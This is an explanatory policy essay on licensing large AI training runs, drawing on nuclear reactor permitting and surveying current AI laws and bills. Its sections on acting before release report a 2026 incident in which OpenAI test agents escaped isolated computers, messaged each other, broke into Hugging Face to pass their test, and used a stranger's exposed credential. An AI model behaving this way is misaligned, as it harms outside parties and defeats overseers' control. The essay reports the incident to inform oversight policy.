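# Licensing large AI training runs and how permitting regimes adapt over time

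## What does it mean to license an AI training run?

A training licence is permission that an AI developer would need from a public authority before training a very large model. Training without a licence would be illegal, whatever the developer planned to do with the model. The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power and medicines, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it builds a plant or sells a drug. It entered American politics in 2023 and is now the subject of a bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as a permit system under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

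A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a file containing a vast quantity of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the finished file has the model. At the start the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. Software feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for weeks or months. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared the product to the auto-complete function on a smartphone, only much larger. That comparison is now dated, because in the later phase of a run, called reinforcement learning, today's models attempt whole tasks, often using a computer, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

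Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). If a developer used 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take 50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Few firms can pay for a run this large. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an American approval system, put the largest training investment of 2017 at $600,000 and the cost of the best models of 2024 at over $100 million each, and projected that a single model could cost $1 billion by 2027.

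A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made danger part of the definition, so that a frontier model is one that *could* have capabilities that threaten public safety on a large scale. They chose "could" because several of the precautions they wanted have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. They also admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute, and suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models.

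### The three parts of a licence

Licensing requires three things: the law forbids an activity to everyone, an official lifts the ban for individual applicants after reviewing each case, and the official can later attach conditions to the permission or revoke it. Without a ban, nobody needs the permission, and an official who must approve every complete form has no real decision to make. Senator Lindsey Graham had all three parts in mind at a hearing in May 2023. According to the rough wording in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he wanted to be sure that "you just can't go build a nuclear power plant", and he wanted an agency that could issue a licence and remove it.

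The conditions can be quite ordinary. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a licensed developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new run. They also noted in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the firm. Licensing the firm is like issuing a driving licence, which covers a person on any road. A training licence in the strict sense covers one particular run, as planning permission covers one building, so even a developer with a spotless record would have to apply again for the next run.

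People often confuse a licence with several similar but weaker tools. Suppose the imaginary developer above wants to start its 100-day run on 1 March.

| Rule in force | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the authority in February and starts on 1 March, whether or not the authority likes the plan. |
| Registration | The developer enters itself and its model on an official list. The registrar checks that the form is complete and does not judge the plan. |
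| Product certification | The run goes ahead. In the summer the developer submits the finished model for tests against a standard. |
| Audit | An outside examiner compares the developer's practices with a set framework and reports. Other rules decide whether a bad report has consequences. |
| Liability | Nothing happens in March. If the model later injures someone, a court may make the developer pay. |
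| Licence | The run may not start until the authority consents. The authority may refuse, or insist on a pause for tests in April, or stop the run in May if the developer breaks a condition. |

"Certification" is an ambiguous term because some certificates are voluntary and others have the force of a licence to sell. The type certificate that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues for an aircraft design is of the second kind, and *Certified Safe* uses that process as its template. But certifying a finished product relies on testing it, and before training there is no model to test, so the authority has to judge the developer's plan, people and security.

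The tools also combine. An authority can demand an audit before it grants a licence, and victims can still sue a licensed developer.

### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. Asked where the line should fall, he said that a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate, according to Tech Policy Press. His written testimony was softer, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", two very different requirements, for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities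 or better, and not for what models could do in 2023. At the same hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a safety review similar to drug approval before a product reached a hundred million people, which would amount to licensing release but not training.

In July Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea in a paper. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they cautioned that not every listed author endorsed every claim. They treated a licence for wide deployment as the more familiar model and a licence for development as a possible complement. Precedents for development licences are rarer, but they found some in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept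 inspections. They reserved licensing for the riskiest AI work, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might well be excessive for that year's models.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who had led the May hearing, published a framework for legislation in September. It combines licensing, registration, audits and liability (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). An independent body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, on condition that they maintained programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Injured people could sue. The licence would apply to the company, and the framework does not require approval for individual training runs. The 2023 proposals left permits for individual runs mostly unspecified, and *Certified Safe*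 filled in much of the detail a year later.

### Where in a model's life the authority could step in

The earliest point at which an authority can require a licence is before a data centre is built. A large data centre is slow to build and hard to hide. Refusing a permit removes the capacity for a dangerous run, but also for the building's other uses, most of which are harmless. Once the data centre is built, the authority cannot use the building permit to control what the owner trains there.

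Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization. The authorization would specify the model's details, a timetable and a forecast of how its abilities should grow, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. Refusing permission at this stage prevents more harm than refusing it later, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, but this is also when the regulator knows least about the model.

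That ignorance is the reason for a further check during training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, known as checkpoints, and an authority could have each one tested against the developer's forecast. If the model were much better than forecast at, say, breaking into computers, the authority could withhold consent for the rest of the run. Under the same proposal, the regulator and developer also use the training period to list the requirements that the finished model must meet and plan an experiment for each.

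A developer's own staff use the model after training, and sometimes during it. Requiring a permit for internal use could prevent harm from a powerful model running with few safeguards on a network that holds valuable assets. It could also cover models that are never released to the public. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of a developer that uses a model to produce intellectual property and sells only the intellectual property. Internal use is difficult to police from outside, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment first among the five major obstacles to its scheme.

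At release, the last stage, the authority can test the actual model and keep an unsafe one from reaching millions of users, but it can do nothing about a copy that has already leaked. If the developer publishes the model file for anyone to download, withdrawing the licence later will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### The case for acting before release

In 2023, the argument for applying licensing requirements before a model's release was based on possible theft, leaks, or problems during internal use. In July 2026, problems did occur during testing.

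OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on closed-off virtual computers, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of the models working through tasks on their own) got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

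This last fact is very awkward for anyone who wants licences at release only. OpenAI would have had no reason to apply for one.

The incident is weaker support for a licence to *start* training. OpenAI's containment failed, but the company had thought it good enough, and a regulator reading the plans in the spring might easily have agreed. An authority with continuing access would have had more evidence. OpenAI's technical report dates the first improvised messages between agents to training runs in May. Later that month, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. In late June, responders traced an alert to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that the tests need not stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that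 OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

An outside inspector might not have stopped the run in June, though this is a guess. Most of what is known about events before July comes from OpenAI, because the company set the dates that METR's investigators could examine, and they did not check its report. Still, a licence with hold points, which are stages that a developer may not pass without fresh consent, would have given someone outside the company the right to ask whether the run should stop.

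### The case for waiting until release or use

The opposing view is that a trained model harms nobody until someone uses it, so the law should regulate use instead of training. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued along these lines at the May 2023 hearing, where Associated Press (2023) quoted her as saying that government should regulate AI "at the point of risk", through rules for particular uses and not for the technology itself. Under this approach, a system that could sway an election would carry disclosure duties, while a harmless one would carry few or none. Existing agencies could begin regulating AI in their own fields at once, without waiting for Congress to create a new agency.

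There are good arguments for this view. A regulator who waits until training is finished has a model to test. A rule on training also burdens research, including research into making AI safer, a drawback that Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged when they warned against premature regulation. A version of this view is also being proposed in Washington. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes an October 2026 draft under which the government could ask a judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass harm.

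Hirono saw that sorting AI by use is difficult because the same tool that writes a joke can help with election fraud. Rules for each use would have to cover everything people do with one model. Montgomery herself conceded, when Graham pressed her, that some AI tools might need a licence.

The premise has also become less accurate since 2023, because it fits a program that only predicts text but not reinforcement learning with a live computer. According to OpenAI, on 13 May 2026 an agent in a training run found a Hugging Face user's exposed credential and used it to search for a file it needed. Any damage was probably trivial, but the model was acting on someone else's systems before its training had finished.

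A defender of the IBM position can reply that this calls for a containment rule, backed by inspections and heavy fines, without requiring anyone to ask permission first. That is probably right for most accidents. A fine deters a developer that can foresee the damage and pay for it, but it does much less about a stolen model, which no court order can recover, or a disaster larger than the company's assets. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely a training run is to lead to either outcome.

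## How does a permit for a hazardous activity work?

Senator Graham's comparison with nuclear power is worth following up because American reactor licensing includes nearly every step found in any permit system. A current example is the reactor that Bill Gates's company TerraPower is building in Kemmerer, Wyoming. In March 2024, TerraPower applied for permission to build from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors, and received it in March 2026.

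### How TerraPower got its permit

A permit system needs a trigger, the test that determines who has to apply. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* states that nobody may build or operate a nuclear power plant without the agency's approval. This test is simple to apply because reactors are easy to identify. If a trigger is vague, cautious firms apply and the rest convince themselves that they don't have to.

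Even a clear trigger gives companies a reason to design around it. TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, will store the reactor's heat in tanks of molten salt, with the turbines on a separate part of the site. According to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*, the company argued that this put roughly two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's authority rather than the NRC's, which its chief executive called "a pretty big regulatory breakthrough". The split is probably harmless there, since the NRC agreed that a turbine failure should not affect the reactor. An AI developer would have the same incentive to arrange its computing so that part of it did not need a permit.

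The company then submits an application, which in this case ran to 14,000 pages. The company must describe the preliminary design and the site, analyze hypothetical accidents, and explain which features would prevent them or limit the damage. A separate report covers the environment. The company does this work because it knows the plant best. If the agency had to find the dangers by itself, the company would gain by keeping quiet about them. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review, which took until May 2024 at Kemmerer.

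The staff then need a standard for judging the application. Without one, an official could approve or refuse anyone, and nobody could show that the decision was wrong. The NRC looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", a phrase that would mean little without the volumes of detailed regulation that spell out what it requires.

The agency may grant a construction permit before the design is finished, provided that the applicant has identified the open safety questions and has a research programme to settle them before the plant is complete. At Kemmerer, for example, the heat exchangers will bring hot liquid sodium close to molten salt, and the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* lists a possible reaction between the two among the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards. TerraPower intends to rule the reaction out by design, or to show that any leak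 would involve negligible amounts, but it needs more research to do either. The Commission authorised the permit anyway and noted that it was not approving the design.

By then, NRC staff had written a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement, finishing in under 18 months, nine months ahead of their first estimate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gave a second opinion and supported the permit. The five commissioners examined whether the staff's findings were complete and reasonable, without repeating the technical work. Without any review, the permit would rest on the applicant's word alone, and the committee's second opinion guards against staff becoming too attached to their schedule. That protection may now be weaker. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that the NRC narrowed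 the committee's role in November 2026.

The law also requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit. People with a stake in the outcome can ask to take part as full parties, and a board of one lawyer and two technical experts then hears the dispute. Local residents may know things about a site that the applicant left out, and they have a strong motive to find such omissions. Nobody contested the Kemmerer application, so the commissioners held the hearing in writing, asking nine questions that the staff and the company answered in January 2026.

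### What the agency can do afterwards

An agency gives up most of its influence over a project if it issues a permit without conditions. For Kemmerer, the staff proposed requiring the company to report every year on its heat-exchanger research. The reports should reveal problems before the company applies to operate the plant, and they help the staff decide what to inspect in the meantime. Inspectors visit the site to check that the company is building what the agency approved.

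The plant's design will also change. NRC staff and TerraPower agreed to consider amending the permit if the company makes a consequential change to the plant's main design criteria or lowers the safety classification of any equipment. Smaller changes go through the company's own quality controls, which the NRC has approved. Without such a threshold, a permitting system would either require paperwork for every minor change or let a company build a different plant from the one approved.

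Permits usually expire. TerraPower plans to seek a 40-year operating licence. An early site permit, which approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, lasts 10 to 20 years. To keep operating after a permit expires, the holder must argue for safety again on current evidence. If permits never expired, the agency would have to prove that an ageing plant had become unsafe.

The agency also needs to be able to stop work temporarily, by suspending the licence, or permanently, by revoking it. Otherwise a rich company could treat fines as a running cost. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may revoke a licence because of a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence's terms, or facts that emerge later and would have justified a refusal at the start. The last ground would matter a great deal for AI, where the most important facts emerge later.

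Either side may think the agency got it wrong, so there has to be a way to appeal. A contested case can go from the licensing board to the commissioners and then to a federal court. Without appeals, officials could punish a company they disliked or favour a friend. But appeals are slow, and the NRC has tightened its procedures. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules that set strict deadlines for hearings and shorten the appeal to the commissioners. The rules apply to contested cases announced from 3 December 2026, and the NRC expects even the most complex hearings to finish within about 13 and a half months.

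Finally, the NRC charges applicants for its reviews, so it can afford more staff when applications increase. Congress has reduced the licensing fees for advanced reactors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Fees cannot quickly replace experienced staff, though. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". A White House budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs.

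TerraPower announced the official start of construction in April 2026. In September its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project. World Nuclear News reported in *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) that TerraPower would seek new bids and did not expect a delay. Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* that the plant was still due to enter service in 2031. TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

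### One licence or two

Kemmerer is following the older of two licensing routes, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations. The company first obtains a construction permit. Later it submits a final safety report on the finished design, and the NRC decides whether to issue an operating licence. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98% of operating American plants were licensed this way.

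The drawback is that a company can spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. NEI, the industry's trade association, says this fear is why the NRC created Part 52 in 1989. Under Part 52, a company can apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The application must contain roughly what an operating licence would require, plus a list of inspections, tests and analyses, with the result the plant must achieve on each. Once the plant is built, the NRC checks the results against the list before it allows the plant to operate.

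Southern Nuclear used this route for two new reactors, Units 3 and 4, at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. It applied in a letter dated 28 March 2008 (NRC, 2012). The NRC accepted the application for review that May and issued an early site permit in August 2009. On 9 February 2012 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 in favour, with the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voting against, according to *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project* (Scheele, 2012). The NRC issued the licences the next day. Before Unit 3 could operate, Southern Nuclear had to meet 398 criteria, according to POWER Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*. NS Energy gives the figure for Unit 4 as 364. Unit 3 began commercial operation on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*.

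Unit 3 took 15 years and four months to go from application to commercial operation, and about a quarter of that was spent waiting for the licence. In 2012 Scheele described the project as $14 billion of construction. By 2023 the cost had reached $34 billion, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had gone through bankruptcy. The combined licence spared Southern Nuclear a second full licensing decision, but it could not protect the company from the problems common in huge building projects.

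The campaign group NIRS fairly criticised the combined licence for putting the public's main chance to take part before construction. A second hearing is possible shortly before the operator loads fuel, but only for petitioners who can show that the plant has failed or will fail one of the agreed criteria. A neighbour who finds a danger that those criteria don't cover can't get this second hearing on that basis.

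The combined licence therefore works only if someone can specify, years ahead and in measurable terms, what makes a finished plant safe. Southern Nuclear could do this because it was building a standard design, the Westinghouse AP1000. TerraPower would have found it much harder because its heat-exchanger research was unfinished. Both routes may soon change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules.

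### The British site licence and its hold points

Britain uses one licence for the whole life of a nuclear site and controls the site through the licence's conditions. Under section 4 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the authority must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety when it grants the licence, and it may add more at any time. Breaking a condition is a crime. In practice, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* explains.

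The licence allows little by itself. In 2022 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turned down an application for Sizewell C, a planned power station on the Suffolk coast, because of the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. It had no technical objection. ONR later granted the licence, but The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence* pointed out that the company still could not start nuclear construction. ONR can require the company to ask permission before starting, and again at each key stage of building and commissioning, up to commercial operation and beyond.

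These stages are hold points. When the licensee reaches one, it submits evidence that the next stage is safe, and it cannot go ahead until ONR agrees, even if ONR is just slow to reply.

ONR can also intervene between hold points. Under condition 19(5), a licensee must halt construction if ONR directs it to, and may not restart without consent. This is a weaker protection than a hold point, because someone at ONR first has to notice the problem and be confident enough to act. The same difference mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff were to carry on with the hacking tests by default. At a hold point, they would have had to make a case for continuing.

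A made-up example shows what hold points add to a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose 100 projects apply, five of them are dangerous, and nobody can tell which from the paperwork. An authority that decides only once can approve all 100 and accept the five dangerous ones, or refuse all 100 and lose 95 good ones. Now suppose a test halfway through catches four of the five dangerous projects and wrongly stops five good ones. The authority can let every project start, and 90 good projects and one dangerous one will finish. This benefit disappears if the dangerous projects do their damage before the test.

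Hold points also let an applicant postpone some of its preparations. When EDF's subsidiary applied for a licence for Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, it divided the standard conditions into those needed for design and construction and those needed for commissioning and operation. ONR expected the arrangements for the two groups to be at different stages of development when it granted the licence. It would have been unreasonable to require finished operating procedures before the power station was built.

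### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting rules

The American and British systems also lean towards different kinds of rule. A prescriptive rule tells the licensee what to do or sets a number to meet. For example, one NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, caps the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in accidents where a water-cooled reactor loses its cooling water. Everyone faces the same limit, an inspector can compare the applicant's calculation with it, and a company over the limit cannot argue that its reactor is safe anyway.

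A prescriptive rule suits only the technology its drafters knew. Kemmerer's reactor uses sodium coolant and a different kind of fuel, and the NRC staff had to grant it four exemptions from existing regulations, including one from the requirements for analysing emergency cooling. Exemptions are a sensible fix, but an applicant that needs many of them is in effect negotiating its own rules. A prescriptive rule can also lead a company to meet the required number and think no further about safety.

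A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the method to the licensee. Condition 19 of the British nuclear licence, for example, requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements to control construction, including documents that justify the safety of what it plans to build. The condition does not mention temperatures or tubes, so it applies to a sodium reactor as well as a water-cooled one. The licensee has to think about its own hazards and set out its argument for safety, usually in a safety case. The drawback is that what counts as "adequate" depends on the regulator's judgement. A weak regulator may accept a document because it is long, and a licensee cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy a strong one.

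In practice, prescriptive and goal-setting rules mix. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) contrasts the prescriptive requirements of Parts 50 and 52 with the newer Part 53, but TerraPower had already used the more flexible approach under Part 50. Its engineers listed possible accidents, from fairly likely to very rare, worked out how the plant would respond to each, and used the results to refine the design until it met the regulator's criteria. The nuclear industry wrote this method, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. Goal-setting tends to work this way because the industry usually knows most about how to meet the goal.

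For AI, a prescriptive rule might require developers to keep the model file on machines with no internet connection. An inspector could check this quickly, but it would rule out a good deal of ordinary work. A goal-setting rule might require developers to show that a well-funded thief could not take the file. This would allow better methods, but the regulator would have to understand computer security as well as the thief does. Prescription looks safer for matters that engineers already understand, such as access controls and record-keeping. Nobody yet knows enough about how a model's behaviour develops to write good prescriptive rules for it, so a licence would have to set goals there, which would leave plenty of room for argument.

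### Which steps carry over to a training run

Much of the permitting process would transfer easily to AI training runs. A developer can write an application, pay a fee, admit inspectors, accept conditions and appeal to a court. Controlling changes would need some thought, because engineers adjust the data and settings of a run all the time. The Kemmerer approach would work if the authority and the developer agreed beforehand which changes are serious enough to need fresh consent. For instance, connecting the model to the internet would need it, but removing duplicate text from the training data would not.

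Public hearings would be harder to adapt to AI licensing. A reactor has neighbours, and the NRC can publish much of the information they need to challenge it. A frontier model could affect almost anyone, and its developer would want to keep its training methods from competitors and its security plans from thieves. A panel of independent experts with access to the confidential material could replace some of the scrutiny, but it would not give the public a say.

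The larger difficulty is that the authority would be approving a training run before anyone fully knows what the model will be able to do. TerraPower's open questions concern known materials in a new arrangement, and its engineers decide what the plant is meant to do. An AI developer chooses the data, model size and training method, and then finds out what the model can do. It can forecast overall performance from smaller models, but particular abilities may still come as a surprise.

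Timing is also a problem. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, however badly the company has built it, so the nuclear danger has a clear starting point and it makes sense to permit construction first and operation later. A training run has no such point. The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's credential, for example, was still in training.

A training run is easier to stop than a reactor. A developer can halt a run at once and resume later from the last checkpoint, whereas nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. But revoking a licence is harder to enforce for a model, because copies may already be in several places, while a reactor stays where it is. Revocation would have to include an order to delete every copy, which the authority could enforce only if it knew where the copies were. The licence could require the developer to keep a register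 of copies, similar to the records British nuclear licensees must keep when they move nuclear material, although a register would not help with stolen copies.

Hold points look like the most useful part of the nuclear system to borrow. The imaginary run from the previous section uses 50,000 chips for 100 days, starting on 1 March. If the last 20 days are reinforcement learning, the hold points might fall as follows, not counting the time spent paused.

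| Hold point | What the authority examines before it consents | Nearest stage for a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the run starts | The training plan, the data centre's security, and a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models | Start of nuclear construction |
| 26 March and 20 April: a quarter and half of the planned compute (4.3 × 10²⁵ and 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Tests of the latest checkpoint against the forecast | Later construction stages |
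| 20 May: reinforcement learning starts | Whether the model can get out of its closed-off computers, and who is watching it | Loading the fuel |
| 9 June: the developer's staff start to use the model | Tests of the finished model, and limits on what it can reach | Commissioning |
| Release | Safeguards against misuse, and whether the developer could withdraw the model | Commercial operation |

The third row matters most because from then on the model is acting on computers as well as predicting text. The order of the checks also matters. The Hugging Face attack started in a test of hacking skills, so an authority that required such tests before checking containment could cause the accident it was trying to prevent.

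Speed would be an obstacle. The NRC was proud of finishing the Kemmerer review in under 18 months, but the imaginary run would be over in 100 days. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, each day of waiting would cost $2.4 million (50,000 × 24 × $2), unless the developer found other work for the chips. Under Part 52, a power company can get approval for a site and, as the NRC puts it, "bank" it for later use. Similarly, a developer could have its data centre's security approved once, well before any run, and rely on that approval for several runs, which would avoid some of the delay. Pre-approving a training method, like certifying a reactor design, would be less useful because developers change their methods too often.

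A hold point could also become a formality. By 20 May the developer has spent most of the money, and an official who refuses consent will face the same anger as one who forbids a finished power station to open. The Vogtle approach would help. Before the run starts, the authority and the developer could agree on the results that would stop it, such as a checkpoint that can break into a well-defended network without help. An official who refused consent would then be applying terms that the developer had accepted in February. But agreed criteria cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so the authority would also need the British power to order a halt for other reasons.

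## How close do current AI laws and bills come to a licence?

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to get permission before it starts training a model. The existing laws mostly make developers notify an authority, publish safety documents and report accidents. China does in practice require permission before a model is released, and in the summer of 2026 the American government seemed to be requiring it too, without a statute. One bill in Congress would go further and require companies to get permission to develop a large model.

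### The laws on the books

The EU's AI Act applies earliest in a model's life. It treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The imaginary run of 50,000 chips would pass it on the sixth day, but its developer would know this from the plan, so the two-week period could start before training began.

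The Commission can't respond by forbidding the run. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, fine the developer, and tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are strong once a model is on sale, but they give the Commission little control over a run in progress.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework but cannot reject the framework for being too weak. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January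 2027, follows the same pattern but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires the largest developers to register with the state. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it.

China's rules resemble a notification requirement but work more like a licence to release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a service capable of swaying public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials test the model's answers, largely for forbidden political content, and the company waits to be added to the official list before launching. The measures exempt research and development that does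 not serve the public, so a Chinese company can train any model before applying.

### Clearing models without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models in response. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the order as creating a voluntary process for developers to share their models with the government before public release. The order included a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

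*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what happened next. The Center is a left-leaning Washington think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but most of the events in its account are on the public record. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Export controls limit which foreigners may receive a technology. A company that sells a model online can't easily tell which customers are foreign, which may be why the controls led to everyone losing access.

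Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, and it had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models and declined to publish it.

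The Center argues that these steps together gave the president control over the same things a licensing authority controls: the standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public may have it. It does not claim that any single step created a licensing system. OpenAI could have refused the request in June, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In the Center's view, a company does not comply voluntarily if it does so because it saw the government punish a competitor.

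The administration's case rests on the wording of the order, which made sharing models voluntary and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The government only made a request to OpenAI. Export controls are much older than the order, and a government may use them on a dangerous technology without setting up a permit system for the whole industry. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

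Two of the three parts of a licence were roughly present that summer, since officials decided case by case and could attach conditions or withdraw a model. The third, a general ban, was missing. No law forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had gone ahead despite the officials' request. "De facto licensing" is still a fair name for what OpenAI experienced, but it lacked most of what made the Kemmerer process respectable. TerraPower knew the standard it had to meet, could read the staff's reasons, and could have appealed. The arrangement for AI models also applied only to release, and nothing in the Center's account suggests that officials asked to approve a training run.

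### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills would give the government a lawful way to stop a dangerous model. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed revisions on 19 November.

The July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (printed in the bill as "10✖26"), counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise but not lower it.

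One clause requires registration, though its wording resembles a training licence. A large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it. The fine for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, which would add about 0.4% to the imaginary run's chip costs of $2.4 million a day.

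The bill would create licences, but for inspectors rather than developers. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess its safety measures continuously and report at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would include models used only inside the company, which neither a licence to release nor the Chinese rules would cover. The inspectors would have access to the company's systems, records and staff. They would have a good incentive to look hard, because they would lose their licence if models they had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. They could not stop a training run, but if they found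 an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend the development, internal use or release of the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

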